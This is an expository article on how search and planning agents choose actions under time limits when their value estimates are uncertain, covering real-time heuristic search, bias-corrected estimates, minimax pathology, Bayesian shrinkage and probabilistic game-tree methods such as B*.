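# Choosing actions in limited time when an agent is unsure of its own value estimates

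## The decision problem and its basic concepts

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that selects actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot arm, a chess program or the software that steers a delivery vehicle. An agent usually chooses by calculating the consequences of each available action, but the calculation is usually too long to finish. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) note in *Selecting Computations* that exact solutions are intractable in almost all realistic instances of game playing, robot path planning and several other families of problem. The agent therefore acts on estimates of how good its actions are, and some of these estimates are much less reliable than others.

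In an example from Gu's (2021) *Metareasoning for Heuristic Search Using Uncertainty*, a child runs into the road in front of a moving car, and the car's planner may have a tenth of a second to commit to its next action. Gu traces the study of such problems to the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s distinguished ordinary rationality, which maximises expected utility, from "type II" rationality, which also takes into account the time and effort spent deliberating.

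*A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that must get to the airport by taxi or commuter train. It has a partial plan for each, and each plan needs five more minutes of computation, but both options expire in six minutes. If the agent divides the time evenly, it will finish neither plan. It therefore has to spend nearly all its time on one, and it must rely on estimates to choose which, because it hasn't yet worked out where either plan leads.

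### Estimates, lookahead and the frontier

A value estimate is the agent's computed guess at how good an action or a state is. A state is the whole situation at one moment, such as a position on a chessboard. A chess program with ten seconds for each move cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it explores some of the possible continuations a few moves deep before choosing a move. This is called lookahead. The positions where the program stops exploring form the frontier, and it scores them with a formula that might count the pieces on each side. A backup rule then turns these scores into values for the moves available now. The simplest rules pass a single best number up the tree of moves, allowing for the opponent's best replies, while others pass up more information than a single number.

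Route planners follow much the same cycle. In *Real-Time Planning as Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Mitchell, Ruml and colleagues (2019) study real-time search, where an agent must choose each action within a fixed time. They credit the standard procedure to Richard Korf's 1990 work. The agent expands a fixed number of states, generating the states one step beyond them. It uses the frontier to estimate the cost of reaching the goal through each available action, then commits to the action with the lowest estimate. It also corrects its stored estimates so that it does not loop if it returns to the same state. Then it repeats the process from the state it reaches.

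If the chess program's formula gives a move a value of 10 with no indication of the likely error, that 10 is a point estimate. A belief is a probability distribution over the true value of an action or state. For example, a belief about the move might be roughly described as centered on 10, with about a two-thirds probability that the true value is between 9 and 11. Beliefs about two actions can differ greatly even when their point estimates are the same.

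"True value" can also mean two things. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish the cost of the best solution through a state, which depends only on the problem, from the cost that an agent with limited computation can expect to achieve through that state. The second cost is usually higher. For example, a move that wins only if the program finds eleven precise replies is worth less to a program that will probably miss one.

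Work on games and decision theory mostly maximises value, while work on search and routing minimises cost. Changing the sign converts one into the other, but an optimistic estimate is too high when it measures value and too low when it measures cost. Classical search deliberately uses optimistic estimates. The A\* algorithm, a standard method for finding lowest-cost paths, ranks states by f = g + h, where g is the cost of reaching the state and h is a heuristic, a quick guess at the remaining cost. If h never exceeds the real remaining cost, f is a lower bound on the cost of any solution through that state, and an algorithm with time to finish can use this bound to prove that it has found the lowest-cost path.

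Mitchell and colleagues object to choosing an action by f when the search has to stop early, because f is a lower bound on cost and a rational choice requires the expected cost. Suppose two routes have lower bounds of 20 and 22 minutes, and the first typically overruns its bound by 10 minutes and the second by 2. The expected times are then 30 and 24 minutes, so the route with the lower f is the worse choice.

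### Three sources of uncertainty

An agent can be uncertain even when the problem is deterministic. In the airport example, the timetable and the layout of the terminals already determine which plans will work. The agent is unsure only how long it will take to find a plan and how long that plan will take to carry out. Mitchell and colleagues likewise attribute the uncertainty in real-time search to the parts of the problem that the search has not computed.

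Theorists call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. For example, the definition of pi determines whether its billionth digit is even, but someone who has not done the calculation can hardly do better than a 50% guess. *New report* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, describes a reasoner that knows a programming language and a program but not the program's output. Standard probability theory cannot represent such a reasoner because an ideal Bayesian, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, knows the consequences of all its beliefs.

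In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein found no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposed a criterion that treats probabilities as market prices. The probability of a sentence is the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. Good prices should approach the right answer well before slow deduction reaches it.

A planning program needs much less, perhaps a rough distribution over the value of each of a few actions, and even that need is disputed. In the comments on the forum post *Applications of logical uncertainty*, one commenter calls every search problem in AI an instance of logical uncertainty. The post's author agrees but replies that having such uncertainty does not oblige anyone to represent it with probabilities. Much of the disagreement about action choice is over whether an agent needs to represent its uncertainty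 this way.

Uncertainty about value estimates is different from chance in the world. A backgammon program cannot predict the next roll of the dice, however much it computes. But more lookahead reduces its uncertainty about how good each move is on average over the rolls, and with unlimited computing power it could calculate that average exactly, leaving no error in its value estimates. Some programs add randomness, for instance by playing out random continuations of a chess position and averaging the results. Chess itself involves no chance, so the variation in those results is sampling error, which more computation reduces.

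A third source of uncertainty is error in a learned value function. Many programs score frontier states with a function fitted to past examples, and it can be wrong because the examples were few or did not resemble the state being scored. Running the function again on the same state gives the same wrong value. Better training data would help, and so can looking further ahead, because less remains to be estimated near the end of the problem. Epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about whatever an agent has not learned or computed, so it includes learned error and uncomputed consequences but excludes chance events such as dice rolls. An agent that mistakes one source for another may use its remaining time on computation that cannot resolve its uncertainty.

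### What to compute, when to stop, what to do

An agent in this position has to decide which computation to run next, when to stop computing, and which action to take. Metareasoning is the name for the first two decisions, reasoning about which reasoning to do. Hay and colleagues call the choice of computations the metalevel problem and the choice of a real action the object-level problem, and their model keeps all three decisions visible. The agent's situation is the list of results that its computations have produced so far. It may run another computation at a cost c, or it may stop. On stopping it takes the action with the highest expected value given those results, so that after N computations its net return, in expectation, is

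max μᵢ − cN,

where μᵢ is the expected value of action i at that moment.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the corresponding rule for stopping. It defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision minus the cost of computing. Stopping has a value of zero by definition, so the agent stops when no computation has a positive value. Both parts of metareasoning are used in robotics, where *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) reviews separate lines of work on when best to stop planning and start moving, and on how to choose among computations.

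Many algorithms use a single number to answer more than one of these questions, which can lead to poor choices. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, an agent is nearly certain about the cost of its best-looking action and very unsure about the cost of a rival that looks slightly worse. If it had to move now, it should take the best-looking action. If it has time for one more computation, it may well do better to examine the rival, since another look at the favourite is unlikely to change its choice. Joseph Pemberton and Richard Korf had found a related effect in 1994 in experiments on small random trees, where expanding states by the lower bound f and then choosing the action by expected cost did better than using f for both.

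Hay and colleagues point out that a bad move in a simulation wastes only computing time, whereas algorithms for bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly picks among slot machines with unknown payouts, are designed for trials that all have real consequences. Researchers who study sampling therefore measure simple and cumulative regret separately. Bandit algorithms also make no provision for stopping, because their designers assumed an endless sequence of trials.

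### Fixed budgets and the cost of time

Whether an agent must decide when to stop computing depends on how the problem treats time. Under a fixed budget, the agent has a set number of computations or seconds before each action and gains nothing from unused time, so it decides only what to compute and which action to take. Mitchell and colleagues work in this setting and say explicitly that their agent does not have to weigh further search against acting immediately.

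When each unit of time carries a penalty, further computation is worthwhile only if it is expected to improve the decision by more than the delay lowers utility. Gu reproduces a diagram from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 book *Do the Right Thing* in which both the quality of the agent's decision and the penalty for delay rise as it computes, and the net utility of acting is the difference between them. Suppose another second of lookahead would improve the decision by 0.3 on average, but a second of delay lowers utility by 0.5. The agent should then act now. If it instead had a fixed time budget with a second left, it should use that second. Mitchell (2018), in a thesis also titled *Real-Time Planning as Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, describes two algorithms that weigh better decisions against delay. Mo'RTS can keep the agent where it is to gain time for search. Slo'RTS is for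 agents that cannot stand still, and may choose a slower action to allow more time for planning while the action is carried out.

Deadlines make the problem harder because the agent may not know when its time runs out. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) observes that ordinary temporal planning accounts for the time it takes to carry out a plan but ignores the time spent making it. Elboher and colleagues show how much planning time can matter with a numerical version of the airport trip, in which the agent must reach terminal C within 30 minutes.

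| | Train | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Known part of the trip | leaves in 6 minutes, takes 22 | 2 minutes to call, 20 to ride |
| Part not yet worked out | bus between terminals: 10 minutes (probability 0.2) or none (0.8) | payment: 1 minute or 10, equally likely |
| Computation still needed | 8 minutes | 4 minutes or 8, equally likely |

If the agent must complete a plan before it moves, it cannot use the train, which leaves before the planner can finish. The best policy is then to spend all the time on the taxi plan, which succeeds with probability 0.25. An agent that may start moving earlier can work on the taxi plan for four minutes and take the taxi if that yields a plan that arrives in time. Otherwise, it boards the train and keeps planning on the way. This policy succeeds with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85, but boarding the train commits the agent, which can no longer take the taxi.

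### Expected regret and risk aversion

Expected regret is the average loss from choosing one action when another may be better. If the agent chooses A over B, the loss is V(B) − V(A) when B has the higher true value and zero otherwise. The average includes the cases where the loss is zero, so an action with a 1% chance of being worse by 50 has an expected regret of 0.5.

Mitchell and colleagues (2019) call this quantity "risk" in their paper on Nancy, a search algorithm that keeps a belief about each available action, and so do Fickert, Gu and colleagues (2020) in the sequel, *Beliefs We Can Believe in*. The formula in the earlier paper averages only over the cases in which the choice was wrong, which would give 50 in the example above. But the computation that Mitchell and colleagues describe weights each loss by its probability, as does the pseudocode in the sequel, so both papers in practice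 use the average over all cases.

The word "risk" can suggest risk aversion, a preference for less variable outcomes even when their expected value is lower. A sufficiently risk-averse agent takes a certain payoff of 9 over a coin toss that pays 20 or nothing, although the toss is worth 10 on average. Minimising expected regret favours the toss. Choosing the toss loses 9 half the time, an expected regret of 4.5, while choosing the certain 9 loses 11 half the time, an expected regret of 5.5. The difference between the two regrets equals the difference between the two average payoffs. This is because expected regret is the expected value of whichever action turns out best minus the expected value of the action chosen, and the first term is the same whatever the agent picks. Minimising expected regret in the final choice is therefore the same as maximising expected value. Expected regret is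 useful earlier, when the agent is deciding what to compute.

### An example with two actions

Suppose an agent has two actions and higher values are better. Action A has a raw estimate of 10, and the error of that estimate has a standard deviation of 1. Action B has a raw estimate of 10.5, with an error standard deviation of 4. In chess, A might be a quiet move that the program has examined in depth, and B a sacrifice that it has followed for only a few moves. Raw estimates come straight from the lookahead, before any adjustment for what moves of that kind are usually worth. The standard deviations measure how far such estimates tend to miss the true value, not luck in the game.

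The description doesn't specify what a typical action is worth, whether the two errors are related, whether any time remains, or what the agent would give up by using it. Any of these could determine which action is better. Agents might also pass over B for different reasons: one may be averse to risk, while another may think 10.5 overstates what B is worth on average.

In the oldest approach, the agent relies on its best point estimate and uses all available time for deeper lookahead. In another, it keeps a probability distribution over each action's value and uses the whole distribution when backing up information from the search frontier. Metareasoning methods direct the remaining computation to wherever it most lowers expected regret. Sampling methods from the bandit literature allocate simulations by rules whose guarantees require no prior beliefs about the actions. More cautious methods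 penalize an action in proportion to the uncertainty of its estimate, often by ranking actions on a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a multiple of its standard error.

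## Trusting the best estimate and searching deeper

The oldest approach treats every value estimate as if it were correct. In the two-action example, the agent ignores the standard deviations of 1 and 4 and prefers B because its estimate of 10.5 is higher than A's 10. If time remains, the agent explores both actions more deeply, and it switches to A if B's estimate drops to 9.4 while A's stays near 10.

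Leaving out uncertainty saves a lot of computation. To pass a point estimate up the tree, a program compares two numbers and keeps the better one. Mitchell and colleagues stored each belief as probabilities at 100 possible values, and one of their backup rules combines two beliefs by going through every pair of values, or 10,000 pairs per step. A program that keeps only point estimates can use that time to explore more states. Deeper search can also make estimates unnecessary. Once a line of play ends in checkmate or a route reaches its destination, the outcome is known, and the reliability of the earlier estimate no longer matters.

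### Korf's real-time search

Game programs worked this way long before route planners did. Korf (1987), in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, observed that existing heuristic search algorithms could not commit to a move until they had found an entire solution, and he adapted the lookahead of game programs to problems with a single agent. His method, which he set out at greater length in 1990, repeats three phases:

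1. **Expand.** The program explores from the agent's current state to a limited depth. It gives each frontier state n the score f(n) = g(n) + h(n), the cost of getting there plus the heuristic guess at the rest.
2. **Back up.** Each state above the frontier takes the lowest f among its successors. Korf called this minimin search, because one agent makes all the moves and picks the minimum at every level, whereas a game program has to alternate between its own best move and its opponent's.
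3. **Move and update.** The agent takes one step towards the frontier state with the lowest f and stores a revised h for the state it has just left. It takes only one step because the next lookahead may recommend a different second step.

The revised h prevents the agent from going back and forth forever. Suppose a robot is at the end of a blind alley, with the goal just behind the wall. The end of the alley has an h of 2, the next cell back has 3, the one after that has 4, and each step costs 1. The robot has to back out one cell. With the old values, returning to the dead end would then cost 1 + 2 = 3 and continuing outwards would cost 1 + 4 = 5, so the robot would return and repeat this indefinitely. With the update, the dead end's h rises to 1 + 3 = 4 when the robot leaves it. Returning now costs 5 as well, and the robot gets out either immediately or after one more visit to the dead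 end.

Korf's follow-up, also titled *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, proved that this is enough to reach a goal in any finite problem where every step has a positive cost and the agent can always still reach a goal from any state it enters. The guarantee fails if one-way edges lead into a trap. The paper described two versions of the update. RTA\* stores the second-best value in the state the agent leaves, since that is the best estimate of what the agent would find if it came back. LRTA\* stores the best value, which makes it suitable for repeated trips. If the initial guesses never overestimate and the agent solves many problems with the same goals, its values eventually become exact along every optimal path.

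Korf tested the method on sliding-tile puzzles, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a square frame with one empty space. He used 1,000 random starting positions for each puzzle size, and solutions generally got shorter as the lookahead got deeper.

| Puzzle | Lookahead in moves | States generated per move | Average solution length | Average optimal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tiles | 10 | 92 | 42 | 21 |
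| 15 tiles | 22 | 2,622 | 106 | 53 |
| 24 tiles | 25 | 4,057 | about 400 | about 100 (estimated) |

The solutions were two to four times longer than necessary, but the program found them in at most tens of seconds, and Korf reported that heuristic search had never solved the 24-tile puzzle before. Much of the search depth came from a shortcut called alpha pruning. With a suitable heuristic, f never falls along a path, so once the program has found a frontier state with an f of 30, it can abandon every path whose f has already reached 30. On a 99-tile puzzle, with a limit of 100,000 states per move, the program could search 50 moves ahead with pruning and 10 without it. The pruned search chose the same moves as the full search would have.

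### LSS-LRTA\*

The most popular descendant of this method is Local Search Space Learning Real-Time A\*, or LSS-LRTA\*, by Sven Koenig and Xiaoxun Sun. Kiesel, Burns and Ruml (2015), in *Achieving Goals Quickly Using Real-time Search*, describe how it differs from LRTA\*. It runs an A\* search from the agent's position and stops after a set number of expansions rather than at a fixed depth. This makes the time for each lookahead more predictable, because searching to the same depth can take very different amounts of work from different states. It then uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, to carry values back from the frontier and revise h for every state it expanded, whereas LRTA\* revises h only for states the agent has visited. The agent then travels all the way to the frontier state with the lowest f and searches again from there.

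Koenig and Sun (2009), in *Comparing Real-Time and Incremental Heuristic Search for Real-Time Situated Agents*, tested LSS-LRTA\* against D\* Lite on characters that must cross terrain they can see only in part. D\* Lite repairs its previous search when the agent discovers an obstacle. LSS-LRTA\* could do better when time was short or when the initial h-values were not generally misleading. The second condition matters for the whole approach, because an agent that takes its estimates at face value needs them to be roughly right.

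Travelling all the way to the frontier turned out to be a weakness. Kiesel and colleagues tested the algorithm in a platform game where a knight jumps through a maze and the program plans the knight's next moves while it carries out the current ones. They measured the time from receiving the problem to reaching the goal. The knight usually arrived sooner if it moved one step per lookahead, or if it moved to the frontier but the program used the whole journey for the next lookahead. The standard version plans only as long as the one-step version does for a single action, then commits to a long series of actions.

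### From a lower bound to an expected cost

Heuristics usually come from a simplified version of the problem. For sliding tiles, the standard one adds up how many squares each tile is from its place, as though tiles could pass through one another. No real solution can be shorter than this total, so f is a lower bound on the solution's length rather than its expected length.

f underestimates more when more of the journey remains, so it makes states far from the goal look better than they are. An equal bias everywhere would be harmless because it would leave the order of the actions unchanged. Kiesel and colleagues illustrate the result with a small grid in which the agent should simply walk right. Seven cells share an f of 4, but only two of them are on the optimal path. If the program stops before it has generated all seven, those two may not be among its options.

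Their remedy is f̂, read "f-hat", which corrects the estimate for this bias:

f̂(n) = g(n) + h(n) + d(n) · ε

Here d(n) is the estimated number of steps from n to the goal, and ε is the average amount by which h is too low per step. If h were perfect, moving from a state to its best successor would leave f unchanged, because g would rise by as much as h fell. If f instead rises from 9 to 9.2, h was too low by 0.2 for that step. The program learns ε during the search by averaging these differences over all the states expanded.

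If ε is 0.2, a state with g = 5, h = 12 and 12 steps to go has an f of 17 and an f̂ of 19.4. A state with g = 14, h = 4 and 4 steps to go has an f of 18 and an f̂ of 18.8. The first state looks better by f, but the second looks better by f̂, because most of its total is g, which the agent already knows. The same logic applies to backed-up values. If a state 12 steps from the goal gets its value from a frontier state 7 steps from the goal, the correction covers only those 7 steps.

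When actions in the platform game were short and the program had little time to plan each one, the knight reached the goal much faster if the program used f̂ rather than f both to order the search and to choose where to go. As actions became longer, f̂ began to do slightly worse than a version that used f but considered only completely explored layers of equal f. Kiesel and colleagues suspect that f̂ sometimes overestimates and so misses the best paths. When they replaced the accurate heuristic with straight-line distance, on smaller maps, the ranking of the algorithms stayed the same. With the correction, the agent is still guaranteed to reach a goal in a finite problem, because if it kept circling among the same states, its stored values would stop changing, ε would fall to zero, and f̂ would become f again.

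So f̂ is a better point estimate than f and takes little more computation, but it is still a single number. If actions A and B are equally far from the goal, the correction moves both estimates by the same amount and B stays 0.5 ahead. The choice still doesn't take into account that B's error is four times as variable as A's, even though the action with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated (the optimizer's curse).

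### Chess

Chess is the best-known success of this approach. Claude Shannon set out the design in 1950. Its backup rule, minimax, assumes that each side makes its best move. Alpha-beta pruning greatly reduces the work of searching. Suppose a program has established that one move is worth 5, then examines another and finds a reply that limits its value to at most 3. The program can skip the opponent's other replies to that second move because it is already worse than the first. If the program examines moves in the best order, such cuts roughly double the depth it can reach in the same time. However, the program is treating 5 and 3 as exact. If each score could be wrong by 2, it might have discarded the better move.

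In practice, depth has more than made up for this. Ken Thompson linked the strength of chess programs to their search depth in 1982, and designers spent the following years building faster machines. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second in 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by two wins to one with three draws. Six games are too few to settle which was the stronger player, but later programs clearly showed that computers could outplay people. In 2020 Stockfish, one of the strongest, began using a small neural network to score positions but kept its alpha-beta search.

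Checkers is an even clearer example of search replacing guesses with facts. The program Chinook, which won the man-machine world championship in 1994, had a database with the exact result of each of the roughly 444 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces. Its searches occasionally reached this database from the first move of a game.

These programs do take some account of how reliable their estimates are, though without using probabilities. A count of the pieces is unreliable halfway through an exchange of queens, so chess programs keep searching until the captures are over and only then apply the formula. Deep Blue's victory is also weak evidence of how a program that kept beliefs would have done, because nobody built one with comparable hardware and effort.

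### A tree in which the lowest f misleads

In 1994, Pemberton and Korf constructed a small example in which the best point estimate leads to the wrong action. An agent at A can move to B1 or B2. Each of these leads to two more states, and each of those has two final edges that end at goals. The agent knows the costs of the first two edges on every route. It knows only that each final edge has a cost between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Since a final edge could have a cost of 0, h is 0 and f is the sum of the known edge costs.

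| Route | First edge | Second edge | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1, then C1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| B1, then C2 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| B2, then C3 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| B2, then C4 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

C1 has the lowest f, so minimin sends the agent to B1. However, the agent can see two levels ahead, so after its first move it will see all four final edges below its new position and can head for the best one.

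If the agent moves to B2, the known edges cost 0.86 by either route, and it will take only the lowest-cost of the four final edges. The probability that all four cost more than t is (1 − t)⁴, and the expected minimum is the area under that curve from 0 to 1, which is 1/5. The expected cost through B2 is therefore 0.86 + 0.2 = 1.06.

At B1 the agent also chooses among four final edges, but paths through C2 start 0.2 higher than paths through C1, because the edge to C2 costs 0.5 and the edge to C1 costs 0.3. The probability that the total cost exceeds 0.79 + t is (1 − t)² while t is below 0.2, because no path through C2 can cost that little, and (1 − t)²(1.2 − t)² after that. The area under this curve is about 0.276, so the expected cost through B1 is about 1.066. B2 is better because it offers four good chances of a low cost, rather than two very good ones and two poor ones.

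Using f̂ does not solve this problem. The smaller of two final edge costs averages 1/3, so C1 has an expected cost of about 1.123, and C3 and C4 each have about 1.193. An agent that follows the lowest expected cost still goes to B1, which would be right if it had to choose its whole route now. But it can choose the rest of the route later, and the expected value of the minimum cost is lower than the lowest expected cost. A backup rule that backs up only one state's expected cost ignores this difference.

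But choosing B2 saves only 0.006 here, or about 0.6% of the cost. One more level of lookahead would show the agent all eight final edges before it moved and lower its expected cost to about 0.967, saving more than fifteen times as much as the better backup rule. According to Mitchell and colleagues, Pemberton and Korf themselves concluded that choosing by exact expected values was barely better than minimin and impractical for anything but tiny trees, even with a computer algebra package generating the formulas. Pemberton's later approximation, k-best, uses only the few best frontier states under each action, but he judged that too complex as well.

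### Where to spend a few expansions

The approach also needs a rule for which states to explore, and the usual rule is to explore whatever currently looks best. Mutchler (1983), in *Search with Limited Resources*, gives a game-show example in which this is a mistake. A contestant must choose between a box, which she knows contains $2,000, and whatever is behind a curtain. Past shows suggest that the curtain hides something worth $1,417 on average, but occasionally $5,000. If she has to choose now, she should take the box, but if she can look at one of them first, she should look behind the curtain. If one curtain item in ten is worth $5,000 and the rest are worth less than $2,000, looking adds $300 to her average winnings.

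Mutchler (1986), in *Optimal Allocation of Very Limited Search Resources*, studied trees where every state has two successors and each edge costs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A searcher can learn the costs of n edges before choosing a path. The natural rule is to examine edges on the paths to the end points with the lowest current expected cost. Mutchler proved that for every n, this rule is not optimal in some situations. He also proved that for a large class of situations, the rule is optimal if p is at most 0.5 and within a constant of optimal if p is higher. When p is at most 0.5, a state has on average at least one zero-cost edge leading out of it, so a path with a low cost so far has a good chance of continuing at low cost. This may be why following such a path works well.

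Mutchler's rule ranks states by expected cost, which makes it closer to f̂ than to f. His proof therefore applies even to an agent that has corrected its estimates for bias, though later researchers often cite it as a result about expanding the state with the lowest f.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

All of this assumes that looking further ahead improves decisions. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found mathematical models of games in which it makes them worse, an effect called minimax pathology. To see how it arises, suppose every position is either won or lost for the player to move, each position offers two moves, and the scoring formula is wrong about 10% of frontier positions, independently of one another. If both moves lose, the program wrongly scores the position as a win whenever the formula is wrong about at least one of the two resulting positions,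 which happens 19% of the time. If both moves win, the program wrongly scores the position as a loss only when the formula is wrong about both, which happens 1% of the time. If one move wins and the other loses, the error rate is 9%.

The overall error rate depends on how common each case is. In a large tree of this kind where wins and losses occur in stable proportions, about 62% of positions are wins for the player to move, and the error rate after one level of search is about 11.7%, so looking one move further ahead has made the program less accurate. Taking the maximum or minimum of noisy scores tends to select scores that are wrong, and each additional level can compound the error.

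Real games rarely behave like this. The simplest explanation is that positions near the end of a game are easier to judge, so the errors at a deeper frontier are smaller. Judea Pearl doubted that accuracy usually improves fast enough to fully explain the difference. Searching deeper also doesn't always bring the frontier nearer the end. In a sliding-tile puzzle, many sequences of moves lead away from the goal, and the states they reach are no easier to score than the starting position. Pearl pointed instead to early endings. Chess has checkmates and other decisive blunders throughout its tree, and a search that reaches one gets an exact value, whereas in the models it would get another noisy score.

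Nau himself attributed the harm from deeper search to the assumption that neighbouring positions have unrelated values. He compared a game in which each final position is randomly a win or a loss with one in which the result depends on the sum of random amounts collected along the way. In the second game, positions that share most of their history tend to have similar values, as they do in chess, where a player who is a rook ahead usually remains ahead after any sensible move. Deeper search made decisions worse in the first game and better in the second.

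The effect also occurs outside artificial games. In 2010 Nau and colleagues examined two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and the 8-tile puzzle, and found situations in all of them where looking further ahead led to worse choices. Deeper search still improves play in these games on average, but an extra level won't necessarily improve a particular decision.

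## Keeping a probability distribution over each value

Minimax pathology arises because the program treats noisy scores as exact. A Bayesian agent instead treats each score as evidence about an action's value. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the values of similar actions, and combines it with the score to get a posterior, its updated distribution over the action's value. If the agent has to act immediately and cares only about expected value, it should choose the action with the highest posterior mean.

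Delcher and Kasif (1992), in *Improved Decision-Making in Game Trees*, applied this idea to pathology. Because even inaccurate evidence is worth using in a Bayesian calculation, they scored positions at several levels of the tree, whereas minimax uses only scores from the deepest level. They used a version of belief propagation, a standard algorithm for updating connected probabilities, to combine the scores, and proposed a heuristic that they say significantly reduces the pathology.

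### Shrinkage

The calculation is simplest when every distribution is normal. Let v be the true value of an action, with a prior of mean m and standard deviation τ. The raw estimate x equals v plus an error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of v by the density of x for that v, so the posterior density is proportional to

exp[ −(v − m)²/2τ² − (x − v)²/2σ² ].

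The exponent is quadratic in v, which means the posterior is also normal. Completing the square gives

posterior mean = m + w(x − m), posterior variance = wσ², where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The weight w is close to 1 if the noise in the estimate is small compared with the spread of true values, and close to 0 if the noise is much larger than that spread. The posterior mean therefore lies between the prior mean and the raw estimate. The move from the raw estimate towards the prior mean is called shrinkage, and it is larger for noisier estimates.

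The example with actions A and B has so far had no prior. If actions of this kind have true values with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2, the results are:

| | Raw estimate | Error standard deviation | Weight w | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 | 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 9.8 | 0.89 |
| B | 10.5 | 4 | 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 | 9 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 9.3 | 1.79 |

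The agent now prefers A, although B has the higher raw estimate. It still assigns B about a 40% chance of being the better action, because the difference between the two true values has a mean of 0.5 in A's favour and a standard deviation of 2.

This change comes from shrinkage, not risk aversion. Shrinkage lowers an unreliable estimate that is above the prior mean and raises one that is below it. If the raw estimates had been 8 for A and 7.5 for B, with the same errors, the posterior means would have been 8.2 and 8.7, and the agent would have chosen B, even though B was more uncertain and had the lower raw estimate.

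The choice depends on the prior. With the same spread, B is better if the prior mean is above about 9.83. With a prior mean of 9, B is better if the prior standard deviation is above about 5.4, because a wider prior makes a high estimate more believable. The two actions could also have different priors. If B is a chess sacrifice and the sacrifices a program seriously considers are typically worth 11, B's posterior mean is 10.9. An agent that goes by the raw estimates alone is in effect using an extremely wide prior, under which values of 10 and 10,000 are about equally plausible before any search.

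### From intervals to distributions

Game programmers began representing uncertainty with ranges. In 1972 Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and chess master, thought of giving a position an optimistic and a pessimistic value instead of a single score. This idea became the B\* algorithm. Berliner and McConnell (1994) write in *B\* Probability Based Search* that it was meant to let a program stop searching once one move was clearly best. The program stops when the pessimistic value of one move is at least as high as the optimistic value of every other move. Until then, it can search the leading move to raise its pessimistic value, or search the other moves to lower their optimistic values.

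Berliner and McConnell give an example in which a pawn can capture a queen and every other move loses. A later version of their program needs to expand only one position before playing the capture. An ordinary chess program keeps searching the alternatives, even though nothing it could find would change the move.

In practice the ranges of good moves usually overlap, so the program cannot stop this way. Andrew Palay, whose thesis on the subject the Chessprogramming wiki dates to 1983, also pointed out that ranges omit information the program needs. Berliner and McConnell illustrate this with two positions, each with three possible moves:

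| | Ranges of the three moves | Range backed up | Average value of the best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 0 to 99, 0 to 99, 0 to 99 | 0 to 99 | about 74 |
| Position B | 0 to 99, −20 to 40, −40 to 15 | 0 to 99 | about 51 |

The averages in the last column hold if every value in a range is equally likely, the moves are independent and the player will find out which is best. Both positions have the same backed-up range, but A is clearly better because the player has two other good moves if the first turns out badly. Palay therefore replaced the ranges with probability distributions and worked out how to back them up. He also used shallow searches to set the bounds, because a scoring formula often misses threats such as a mate in two moves.

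Palay tested his program on a book of chess tactics. Adjusted for hardware speed, it did nearly as well as Belle, the best chess computer of the time, solving simple problems considerably faster but failing on some deep ones. Berliner's group then built a chess machine, Hitech, to run B\*. Hitech played so well with ordinary alpha-beta search that the group lost interest in running B\* on it, which Berliner and McConnell later called foolish. When they did implement a probabilistic B\* on Hitech, they judged it better than any previous program that used only selective search, and they expected it to benefit more from extra computing power than brute-force programs would.

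### What a player will know later

Minimax has another problem that better scores at the frontier would not fix. Baum (1992), in *On Optimal Game Tree Propagation for Imperfect Players*, argued that minimax misvalues positions because a player who reaches a position further down the tree can search beyond the current frontier, and so will choose with more information than the program has now. The program cannot predict what that information will be, but it can account for the player having it.

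Suppose a player has two moves, and the program estimates that each has a 60% chance of winning. Minimax values the position at 0.6, the maximum of the two probabilities, which is correct if the player will learn nothing more before choosing. The probability product rule gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, the chance that at least one move wins if the two are independent. This is correct if the player will know which moves win before choosing. In an intermediate case, further search will change each 60% independently to either 80% or 40%, with equal probability. The player will then have an 80% move available three times out of four, so the position is worth 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

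Baum concluded that minimax is approximately right near the top of the tree, but a formula closer to the product rule is better near the bottom. This is because the player will choose a move near the top after little extra search, but will have searched far beyond a position near the bottom by the time play reaches it. Baum derived a formula that is correct at every level under a simple model of how search adds information. It beat both minimax and the product rule in experiments on the game of Kalah.

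Baum and Smith (1997), in *A Bayesian-Approach to Relevance in Game Playing*, built a full game-playing program on this argument. Its evaluation function returns a probability distribution, estimated from data, for each frontier position. Frank, in *Rational partial state-graph search*, describes how an early draft of their method would estimate these distributions for chess. The designers sort positions into classes and record how much each position's score changes when the program searches deeper, for example by six moves. The recorded changes in a class become the error distribution for new positions in that class.

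These distributions describe future estimates, which vary less than true values. Suppose one more search would reduce B's posterior variance in the two-action example from 3.2 to 2.4. Before the search, the variance of the future posterior mean is 3.2 − 2.4 = 0.8. The estimate of B should therefore move by about 0.9, the square root of 0.8, even though the true value could easily be 1.8 away from the current estimate. Only the part of the uncertainty that the search will resolve can help the player choose. Baum and Smith simplified this by assuming that any amount of further search has about the same effect.

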